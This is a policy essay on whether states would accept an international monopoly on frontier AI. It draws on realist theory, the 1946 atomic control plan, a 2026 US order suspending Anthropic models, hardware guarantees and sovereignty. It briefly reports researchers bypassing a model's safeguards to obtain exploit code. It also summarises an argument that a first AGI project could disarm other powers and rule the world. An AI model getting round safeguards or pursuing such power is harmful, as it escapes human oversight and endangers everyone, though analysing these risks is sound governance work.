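The United States and China both keep frontier AI in national hands, although the United States rejects global governance while China calls for more of it and offers to host some. China's preferred institutions would give it a larger say in standards and more influence among developing countries, with almost no burden on its own laboratories. The United States has less to gain from taking part because it already has the lead in AI and the chips.

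The United States and China would also each fear, with some reason, the other's influence over an international monopoly on frontier AI. The AI Action Plan says that Chinese companies have influenced international standards, and American officials would presumably worry far more about Chinese influence over the only laboratory allowed to build frontier AI. Washington would think Beijing could win over a UN body in which developing countries had a majority. China could hardly trust a body that relied on American chips and engineers, after four years of American efforts to cut off China's supply of chips.

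The great powers agree on stopping other countries from acquiring dangerous technology. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin pledged in a joint declaration to discuss preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*APEC Summit*, 2026). They also said that the International Criminal Court must respect the limits of its authority. Sputnik's account mentions no pledge about AI, but governments that hold both positions would probably accept a non-proliferation club that included them much more readily than an international body that could tell them to stop developing AI.

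## The argument that no state can entrust its security to a monopoly

The United States and China have particular reasons to distrust each other. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and fear, make a more general argument from self-help, the idea that each state must provide for its own security. By that argument, an international monopoly on frontier AI would be a mistake for Norway as well as for China.

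### The self-help argument

The classic statement of this argument is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz called world politics anarchic, meaning that no government stands above states. A shopkeeper who is robbed can call the police, but a state that is attacked can appeal to its allies or the United Nations without being sure that anyone will come. Waltz concluded that "self-help is necessarily the principle of action in an anarchic order." In a later essay, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*, he wrote that a state without an external authority "cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy".

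In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) reaches a similar view from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some means of hurting the others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. In an interview, *Conversations in International Relations*, he argued that Waltz had tried to rely on only anarchy and the wish to survive, and that security competition doesn't follow without uncertainty about intentions. If states were sure of each other's goodwill, they would presumably have much less to fear from sharing a laboratory.

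Neither text is about AI, but the argument extends to it fairly easily:

1. No authority above states can reliably protect them.
2. States can't be sure of one another's intentions, and a friendly government can turn hostile.
3. Frontier AI may become so useful in war that it decides who wins.
4. If it does, whoever holds it alone can coerce everybody else.
5. An international monopoly would hold it alone, and one state or group might capture the monopoly.
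6. A state that had given up building frontier AI could then neither resist nor catch up in time.
7. So a state that wants to survive should not give it up.

The premise about authority is hard to deny, since any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action against itself. The premise about intentions is also true, but governments don't treat all uncertainty alike. The United States can't prove that Britain will never attack it, yet it worries far more about North Korea's few dozen nuclear warheads than about Britain's 200 or more.

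The only real test of the claim that a sole holder can coerce the rest came between 1945 and 1949, when the United States alone had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union still backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and weren't willing to destroy Soviet cities to end the blockade. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the episode as American restraint, and see no reason to expect the same from whoever builds transformative AI. But it may also show that the bomb was too destructive for most kinds of coercion. AI could be more flexible, because a government could use it to shut down part of a rival's power grid for an evening and then turn it back on, though how much anyone could extort this way is a guess.

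### How a state could take over a common laboratory

Supporters of a monopoly might answer that the argument concerns rivals, whereas an international body would belong to everyone. Waltz anticipated this reply, arguing that a central agency can protect its members only if it is stronger than they are, and that the stronger it gets, the more each member stands to gain by controlling it. He called world government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". That seems overstated for a laboratory with voting rules, but his reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Hardly anybody tries to take over the Universal Postal Union, for example, because they would gain so little by controlling it.

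States could capture the laboratory without soldiers. A bloc with enough votes could legally direct the laboratory's work. Engineers might stay loyal to their home governments and pass on what they learned. The country that supplied the chips could threaten to stop supplying them.

The host country could obstruct other states' access most easily, whatever the treaty promised. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN General Assembly in New York, although it had agreed to admit people the UN invited. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. An AI laboratory with a hundred thousand chips and a power station would be much harder to relocate.

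Mearsheimer argues that institutions basically reflect the distribution of power in the world and rest on the self-interested calculations of the great powers. If he is right, a fair voting system in a body that held the world's only frontier models would last only as long as it suited the strongest members. But he defines an institution as a set of rules that states choose to obey, and this body would also have power of its own. That power would give states more reason to try to control it. The officials in charge could also turn it against the members without any state behind them, a danger that is easy to miss in an argument about states.

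### The same bet with numbers

The self-help argument is incomplete because it covers only the risks of the monopoly. Refusing to join doesn't make a state secure, since it may then have to live with an unrestrained race by others to develop frontier AI.

Consider a middle power with no frontier developer of its own. All the numbers here are invented. Let a loss of 100 stand for the death of everyone in the country, and a loss of 40 for lasting subordination to a foreign power. Over the next thirty years, the government expects the following:

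- **Under a monopoly**, there is a 25 per cent chance that somebody captures it and subordinates the country (0.25 × 40 = 10), and a 2 per cent chance of an accident that kills everyone (0.02 × 100 = 2). The expected loss is 12.
- **In a race**, there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident that kills everyone (0.10 × 100 = 10), and a 20 per cent chance that the winner subordinates the country (0.20 × 40 = 8). The expected loss is 18.

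The government should join if these estimates are right. The table shows the value at which each estimate would reverse that conclusion, with the others held fixed.

| Estimate | Starting value | The race is the better bet if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody captures the monopoly | 25% | above 40% |
| Loss if somebody does | 40 | above 64 |
| Chance of a fatal accident under the monopoly | 2% | above 8% |
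| Chance of a fatal accident in the race | 10% | below 4% |
| Chance that the race's winner subordinates the country | 20% | below 5% |

A leading state might put its chance of subordination after a race at 5 per cent, because it expects to win. The two options then come out equal at 12, so any gain it hopes for from winning makes racing the better choice. Two governments can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about the monopoly.

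The realist also needs to show that a captured monopoly is likelier than a lost race, or worse. Showing that subordination would be terrible isn't enough, because a country can suffer it either way. If subordination were as bad as death in both cases, the monopoly would still be slightly better, at 27 against 30. There is a decent case that capture is worse than a lost race, because several losers of a race might still have chips and engineers, whereas after a capture perhaps nobody outside the monopoly would.

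A realist could also object that nobody knows these probabilities, and that a government shouldn't risk its survival on a choice because it looks better on average. Such a government might prefer the option that leaves it able to respond if things go badly. That preference is reasonable, but a race can also end in ways that nobody can undo.

### Atomic energy in 1946

Governments have seriously discussed one international monopoly over a decisive weapon. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the United States published in March 1946, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could keep less dangerous work, such as research with small reactors. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, produced the report with a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, and the physicist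 Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking.

The report proposed to guard against capture by spreading the Authority's plants and stocks among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would alert everyone else, and the other powers could then seize the plants on theirs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last of several stages, once the controls worked.

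The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. The Soviet government objected to Baruch's plan on several grounds:

- Without the veto, a UN majority friendly to Washington could vote to punish the Soviet Union.
- Foreigners would survey Soviet territory for uranium while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan then collapsed, the Americans would have both the bombs and the maps.
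- An authority that the Soviet Union could not control would decide where it might build nuclear industry, and so interfere in its planned economy.

These fears were reasonable, and the Americans had similar ones. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Truman told Baruch that July not to throw away the country's gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

At the end of December the Commission approved the plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union was ready to veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks petered out in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

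The veto probably mattered less than the argument over it suggests. Acheson thought Baruch's demand was pointless, because if a great power started making bombs, the treaty would collapse and the other powers would arm or fight regardless of any vote. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already given him American designs. He might well have refused any plan, so the plan's failure is only moderate evidence that a better design would have failed too.

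An AI agreement would raise the same problem of stages. Suppose China had to declare and hand over its chips before American companies stopped training. If the deal collapsed halfway, China would have lost its chips, while the Americans would have kept their models and learned where China's computing power was.

### Protection that France refused and others accepted

France built its own nuclear bomb even though it had belonged since 1949 to NATO, whose treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. French work on the bomb had already begun by 1956, when the United States used financial pressure to force Britain and France out of Egypt while Moscow hinted at rocket attacks on both countries. A year later Soviet missiles could reach American cities, so the United States might lose New York if it defended Paris. In 1961 President de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether he would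 really trade New York for Paris. France had already tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960.

No American president could have answered de Gaulle's question convincingly. But de Gaulle also wanted France to count as a great power, and he might have built the bomb even with a perfect American guarantee.

Self-help is not a law of politics, since few states have followed France in building their own nuclear weapons. About thirty states, including Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia, now rely on American nuclear protection and have no nuclear weapons of their own. West Germany relied on it even though it had Soviet tanks on its border and far more to fear than France did. Some allies needed pushing, such as South Korea, which worked secretly towards a bomb in the 1970s and stopped under heavy American pressure. Still, most have lived under American protection for decades,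 and no nuclear power has yet attacked any of them with nuclear weapons.

Two features of this arrangement would be hard to copy in an AI monopoly. American troops in Germany would have been among the first casualties of a Soviet attack, which made the American promise more believable. The allies could also change their minds about going without nuclear weapons. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe, and has engineers who could turn such material into weapons. Members of an AI monopoly would have no similar fallback unless the treaty let them keep large data centres and experienced staff.

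Ukraine is a better case for the realists. It inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union and gave them up. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994, promising to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had never controlled the launch codes, so it surrendered less than people often suppose, and it received assurances rather than a promise of military defense. But its government will surely want to know who would enforce an AI treaty.

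### Eighteen days in June 2026

The closest AI parallel to these cases concerned access rather than weapons. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyberdefence.

According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received an order from the American government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Older models stayed available.

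Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, though it named the models.

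One of the rules Lutnick invoked is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the rule's use against every foreign person in the world unprecedented. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what evidence he had and whether the same capability was freely available elsewhere. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

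Allied governments had no warning. The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own models or would face "digital colonization". Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Carney and Groothuis, along with a British MP who complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing.

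President Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist" but also thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, according to Newsday. At the G7 summit in Evian, he led talks on getting access through "trusted partners", as described in Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency had also lost access to the models, and Brussels had to raise the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

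On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, but its foreign partners still had to wait. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

The episode supports the premise that friendly governments can change course without notice. An ally lost a tool within hours because of a decision one department made alone. It is much weaker evidence about coercion, because Washington doesn't seem to have demanded anything from its allies in return, and they could still use last month's models. Fortune (2026) judged that the damage to trust would outlast the order, since customers now knew they needed a fallback. Under a monopoly, there might be no comparable fallback.

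Supporters can fairly say that an international treaty would forbid what Lutnick did. But the order shows how little a host government needs to do to take control. Lutnick sent a letter to a company that had to obey American law, and didn't seize a building or steal a model. An international laboratory in Virginia would need immunity from such letters, and other states would need a reason to believe that the immunity would hold in a crisis.

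### Keys, exposed sites and chips

Promises alone don't answer the self-help argument, so designers have looked for physical safeguards against capture. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest shared keys for starting a training run. There is a precedent in the Thor nuclear missiles that stood in England from 1958 to 1963, which needed one key from a British officer and another from an American to launch.

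It is hard to decide how many keys a training run should require. Suppose five powers hold one each. If a run needs all five, any holder can block the laboratory's work to win concessions on other issues, which recreates the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. If a run needs only three, any three holders can take control of the laboratory together. Keys that control only the start of training also would not stop a group that seized a finished model from using it. Requiring keys to use the model as well could prevent this, but then a dispute among the holders could shut down hospitals that rely on it.

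Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest a site exposed to a conventional strike, which would give a major power that fears capture a way to respond. This works best if capture is obvious, as when troops surround the building. If the staff secretly give one government better answers than the rest, nobody will know when to strike. A strike also can't destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere. And a power that regrets joining could use the same threat to try to restart the race.

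The most developed idea is to build the safeguards into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that each carry a small extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and enforce rules about what the chip may do. In principle, members could then check that a laboratory was following the agreed rules without trusting its director or host.

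States would have to trust the processor instead, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is a problem. They mention speculation that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and accept that very suspicious states may insist on designing the device together from scratch. If that isn't enough, two rival blocs could each make their own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors agreed. Each processor would block any backdoor in the other. Countries outside the blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs didn't collude. But the United States and China agree on keeping dangerous technology from others, so a country like Brazil might still worry that they would collude.

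Somebody would also have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, inspectors from each bloc and independent tests of every guarantee processor, followed by a much closer examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the closer examination would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. This is fairly good protection against secret training, which takes a great many chips. But they note that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device. The closer examination would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching that device, so preventing theft would depend almost entirely on the cameras, inspectors and independent tests.

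Even perfect detection would not settle how to respond to a violation. Aarne and Petrie assume that states would deter violations by threatening some form of retaliation, so a member's safety would still depend on its own strength or that of its allies, as Waltz would have predicted. Good hardware would give everyone earlier and more reliable warning. But if rival governments came to trust these chips, they could also use them to enforce limits on one another's national data centres without reading anybody's code, and they would then have much less reason to accept a single laboratory.

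## Which kinds of sovereignty a monopoly would remove

Shared keys and guarantee processors might stop one country from taking over an international monopoly, but they would also enforce the monopoly's rules inside every member's data centres. If a chip in Nairobi blocks a forbidden computation, it enforces an outside rule in Kenya without an inspector travelling there. Whether Kenya has then lost sovereignty depends on what the word means. People use it for several things, which a monopoly would affect very differently.

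In *Sovereignty* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four kinds of sovereignty and argued that states have never been as sovereign as many people suppose. He wrote in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001) that sovereignty is "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", so a state can have one kind and lack another.

### Recognition and outside authority

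Legal recognition means that other states accept a country as one of them, able to sign treaties and sit in the United Nations. A monopoly would not change which countries are recognised, since members would join by treaty and recognised states are the ones that sign treaties. Taiwan would be a difficult case because it governs itself, but only about a dozen states recognise it. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the monopoly would depend on its factories, yet China would surely object to its signing the treaty. The IAEA handles the same problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States.

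Freedom from outside authority means no outsider gives orders inside the country. Greece lost much of this freedom in 1898, when six powers installed a commission in Athens to control the salt monopoly, tobacco duties and other revenues for the benefit of foreign creditors. Krasner first called this kind of sovereignty Westphalian, after the peace of 1648. He later renamed it Vattelian, after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because the peace had almost nothing to do with it.

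A monopoly would reduce a state's freedom from outside authority more than any other kind of sovereignty, though how much depends on who enforces the rules. Under the MAGIC proposal, Brazilian officials would still be the only ones giving orders to Brazil's cloud companies, although a treaty would require some of those orders. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese inspectors refuse a training run, which is a clear case of outside authority. Chips that enforce the rules automatically fall between these two cases.

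Governments that accept inspectors sometimes keep a way to refuse them. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If the United States claimed the same exception for its data centres under an AI treaty, China would claim it too. These exceptions would leave both countries largely free from outside authority but would remove most of the treaty's protection.

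### Borders and control at home

A government controls cross-border flows if it can, in practice, regulate the goods, money, people and information that enter and leave the country. Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its borders, but Krasner points out that it could still be free of outside authority.

Most governments have little of this control over AI today. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies Krasner's scheme to AI and gives the example of South Korea, whose data protection authority investigated DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad without proper safeguards. But no regulator can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If the only frontier developer kept its weights private, a government could decide much more easily which new models its people used.

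A member state would also lose control over some of what crosses its borders. The treaty would set where advanced chips may go, so a member could no longer sell them to whichever ally it liked. More data might also leave the country. Kenyan hospitals, for example, would have to send patients' records abroad to use the model on them, unless the international body put some of its machines in Kenya.

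Krasner's remaining kind of sovereignty is effective control at home, meaning a government can enforce its decisions. Zaire lacked it in the 1990s, when unpaid soldiers looted the capital, though the country still had a seat at the United Nations. A monopoly could strengthen this control if it reduced AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks and gave tax offices better tools. It could also weaken this control, because a ministry that runs on a service from abroad stops working when the service does.

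More control for a government isn't always good for the people it governs. DFRLab's 2024 essay *The sovereignty trap* warns that sovereign AI can leave the state with sole authority to define, guarantee or deny rights. Suppose the international body refused to let members use its models to track dissidents. Some governments would call this an attack on their sovereignty. They would be right in a sense, but limiting their power in this way would be a good reason to have the rule.

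### Three meanings of "sovereign AI"

Krasner wrote before governments and chip companies began to talk of sovereign AI, a phrase that now covers all sorts of projects. Stauffacher, in the ICT4Peace Foundation's paper of July 2026, divides it into three claims:

- **Infrastructure sovereignty** is national or regional control over compute, data centres and cloud services.
- **Capability sovereignty** is the ambition to train frontier-class models at home.
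- **Regulatory sovereignty** is the right to set national rules on data, content and the use of AI.

A monopoly removes capability sovereignty by design. The other two depend on what the treaty says.

A member could keep its own data centres and run the international body's models in them. But the body's designers will be tempted to gather the chips in its own buildings so that fewer inspections are needed. Even a member that kept its chips might control little. Yew and colleagues compare today's sovereign AI products with the oil concessions of the last century, which gave Western companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company ran Iran's oilfields for decades and would not let the Iranian government audit its books. A member that owned its chips but could not change the rules built into them would be in a similar position.

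A treaty about building AI can limit a state's freedom to regulate AI by setting conditions on chips, even if it never mentions schools or courts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a set of institutions under which an international agency would harmonise and monitor national safety rules, and states without approved rules could not import advanced chips. Under that part of the scheme, states could still build frontier AI but would give up some of their freedom to regulate it. Under a monopoly with no rules about use, states would lose the right to build frontier AI but largely keep their freedom to regulate how it is used.

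Immunity is a less obvious threat to sovereignty. The laboratory would need immunity from its host country's orders, but international bodies are usually immune from every country's courts. Kenya has used its courts against a developer. In 2023 it suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that scanned people's irises in exchange for digital tokens, and in 2025 the Kenyan High Court ordered the project to delete the data. Suing an international organisation is much harder. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people, but American courts threw out the victims' lawsuit because the United Nations is immune. Unless a monopoly treaty set up its own court or let national courts hear some cases, Kenya would lose the power over developers that it used against Worldcoin.

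Stauffacher's proposal would take much less from states than a monopoly would. He models it on bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system and left other banks to national regulators. Countries kept their big banks, whereas a monopoly would be more like closing all of them and opening one international bank.

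### Four states

No state has complete control over its AI, so a monopoly would remove only partial control. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) divides sovereignty into data, compute, models and norms, each of which can range from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes strong AI sovereignty, in which every input is domestic, from weak AI sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some inputs. By this definition, even the United States has only weak AI sovereignty, because it relies on Taiwan for most of its best chips.

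The table assumes an intermediate design in which the international body alone trains frontier models and decides who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members keep their data centres, subject to monitoring. They run the body's models there and make their own rules about use.

| Kind of sovereignty | United States | India | Netherlands | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal recognition | No change | No change | No change | No change |
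| Freedom from outside authority | Large loss, with inspectors in its main data centres | Real loss, including over public computing | Loss mainly at ASML | Small loss, with few sites to inspect |
| Control of cross-border flows | Loses its chip export controls | Less choice of supplier, perhaps steadier supply | Loses the final say on machine exports | Could gain from guaranteed supply |
| Effective control at home | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall | Could rise most, if the service is reliable |
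| Infrastructure | Keeps it, under monitoring | Keeps it, under monitoring | Keeps it, under monitoring | Has little, and could gain some |
| Capability | Loses a working industry | Loses a serious ambition | Loses a share in European plans | Loses a freedom it can't use alone |
| Regulation | Keeps rules on use | Keeps rules on use | Keeps what the EU leaves it | Keeps rules on use, but immunity may weaken them |

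Some of what the United States would lose is power over the other three countries. Frazier describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips. The Netherlands was in the top tier, with almost no restrictions, while India and Kenya faced caps. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before the caps took effect. India and Kenya had no vote on either decision, and a fair treaty would give them a vote on decisions like these.

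The Netherlands only partly controls its chokepoint in the chip supply chain. In 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship its most advanced chipmaking machine to China. A monopoly would move such decisions from the Dutch government, acting under American pressure, to a body in which the Dutch would have a vote. The Dutch might lose little except their bargaining power, so they should use it while the treaty is still being negotiated.

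India is harder to satisfy. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes its policy as managed interdependence: keeping sensitive infrastructure at home and promoting Indian languages while staying connected to foreign technology. India already depends on foreign chips, so a monopoly wouldn't create that dependence. But the government's IndiaAI Mission offers local developers more than 30,000 subsidised chips, which inspectors would want to monitor. After its nuclear deal with the United States, India opened 14 of its 22 reactors to IAEA inspectors and kept the others closed. It would probably ask for a similar split between civilian and military data centres, and other powers would ask for the same. That would seriously weaken a monopoly, because the chips in a closed military centre can train a frontier model.

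For Kenya, most entries depend on promises in the treaty. Yew and colleagues cite doubts about whether Kenya keeps its sovereignty when outsiders with different interests run its digital projects. If those doubts are justified, a monopoly would replace one dependence with another, and Kenya should care mostly about the terms.

### Powers that states have already given up

Governments have given up large powers before. Twenty-one countries have given their monetary policy to the European Central Bank (ECB). Nearly every state has renounced chemical and biological weapons, and most have renounced nuclear ones. Krasner finds a breach of state autonomy in every major peace treaty from 1648 to the Dayton agreement on Bosnia in 1995. So a government can hardly argue that sovereignty rules out such agreements, and by the reasoning in *Wimbledon*, entering into one is a use of sovereignty. But an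 AI monopoly would require governments to give up more than these agreements did.

A monopoly on frontier AI would cover a much broader technology than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans toxic chemicals as weapons but lets members make them for peaceful purposes. Phosgene, for example, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The same frontier AI model can tutor children and write malicious software, so there is no separate weapon to give up. Monetary policy is a closer comparison, since interest rates affect mortgages and jobs across the economy. But the European Central Bank works through a few financial instruments and is required by treaty to put stable prices first, whereas an AI developer influences the content of millions of separate decisions.

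A state would also find it harder to take back the power to develop frontier AI than to regain control of its currency or build nuclear weapons. When Czechoslovakia split in January 1993, the two new countries shared a currency for less than six weeks, then created their own by putting stamps on the old banknotes. Leaving the euro would be far more painful, because the treaties contain no procedure for it and people would rush to move their savings abroad, but any government can print money. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It was copying a weapon that other countries had built sixty years earlier, and an old-fashioned atomic bomb still frightens people. A state that left an AI monopoly would have to catch up with a laboratory that kept improving.

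A monopoly would also remove some of a state's capacity to defend itself. Countries that adopted the euro kept control of their armies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for research and protection, including work on masks and antidotes, and its Article X provides for help to members under chemical attack. Defensive uses of AI are harder to separate from offensive ones, because a system that finds software flaws for repair can also find them for an attacker. The international body could supply its members with excellent cyberdefences, but they would then depend on it for their security, and under the principle of self-help a state should depend only on itself for that.

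Some states have accepted more dependence than this. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and its constitution still forbids a permanent one. That has worked out well for a small country with a powerful ally, but India, which borders China and Pakistan, is unlikely to do the same.

### When control of AI becomes government

An objector might say that these comparisons miss the point, because anyone who controls a technology that people use for everything is in effect their government. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, makes a version of this argument. It argues that the first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions its systems follow, and that the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers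 without bloodshed and stop anybody from catching up, in which case its board would rule the world.

Forethought calls this speculative and published the note as unfinished work. The argument also applies to whichever project comes first, including an American one. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could take control of it. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop than a single government, because it would have more military power and might own the whole chip supply chain. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* still tentatively favours an international project, and concentration of power is among the main concerns it raises.

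Emery-Xu and colleagues, who are more hopeful, suggest that an international monopoly might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, just as a scientific agency that understood atomic bombs would have no missiles to deliver them. This seems right for AI like today's, which needs other people's factories and soldiers to do much in the physical world, but not if the international body could build its own.

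Controlling an essential input is not in itself governing. Every maker of the most advanced chips, including Taiwan's TSMC, depends on ASML, but ASML does not govern Taiwan. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to consider what more is needed when it examined whether the Lisbon Treaty would turn the European Union into a state. Its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) let Germany ratify the treaty because the Union has only the powers its members confer on it, can't give itself new ones and must let members leave. The court also named matters on which national parliaments need substantial room to decide, including criminal law, police and military force, taxing and spending, and schools. According to its own summary, the court made ratification wait until the German parliament had a larger say in European decisions (Federal Constitutional Court, 2009).

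The court did not object to outside rules as such. As *Defending sovereign statehood against transforming the union into a state* explains, European law takes direct effect in Germany because Germany itself has ordered that it should. By a similar standard, an AI body would be something like a government if it had most of these powers:

- to widen its own mandate without asking members, for example by deciding that ordinary medical AI now counts as frontier AI;
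- to fix how the AI in members' schools, courts and ministries behaves, with no right for members to change or refuse it;
- to cut off a member that has no substitute, for reasons unrelated to safety;
- to enforce its decisions with its own police, robots or cyberweapons;
- to keep members from leaving, by law or because leaving would ruin them.

The power to cut members off is probably the most dangerous in the near term, because it can be used to win concessions on matters the treaty doesn't cover. The ECB has no authority over Greek pensions. But in June 2015 it capped its emergency support for Greek banks, which then closed for three weeks. While they were shut, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms, which included pension cuts, and eight days later their government accepted harsher ones. The ECB maintained that it was following its lending rules, which may well be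 true, but Greece was under the same pressure either way.

A treaty can withhold most of these powers. It can list what the body may do, ban it from owning weapons and require it to ask an independent court before suspending a member. Forethought suggests an interim agreement that members must renegotiate after some years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. It also favours fixed, weighted votes. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But Forethought would have a coalition of democracies govern the project, with benefits and reassurances for other countries. A state outside the coalition would be subject to the body's decisions but have no vote on them.

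It is harder to deny a monopoly the power to make leaving ruinous for its members. A member with enough chips and engineers to manage alone could leave safely, but it could also start building frontier AI in secret.

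## What the right is worth to states that cannot build frontier AI

Very few countries could leave a monopoly and build frontier AI alone, and most of the others would give up almost nothing by joining one. Supporters of a monopoly conclude that this is true of all the others, but the right is probably worth something to perhaps a dozen or two middle powers, even if they have no plan to use it this year.

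### How few states can build

*Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. American companies own some of that 18 per cent, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle run data centres in many countries. Those five companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

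*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, January 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, reports that only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. The others would find it hard to catch up. Worldwide AI computing power has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so a country that doubled its chips every year would still have fallen further behind. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 per cent of the total in 2031.

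Training is also expensive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 memo by 29 authors from Oxford, the Paris Peace Forum and other institutions, put that year's most expensive training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at 480 million dollars, counting chips and electricity but not salaries. It projected that the record would grow 2.4-fold a year, to about 1.1 billion dollars in 2026 and 6.6 billion in 2028. Growth may have been slower, as the record is still in the hundreds of millions in the Epoch AI data to July 2026 that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. But developers now disclose too little for outsiders to be sure.

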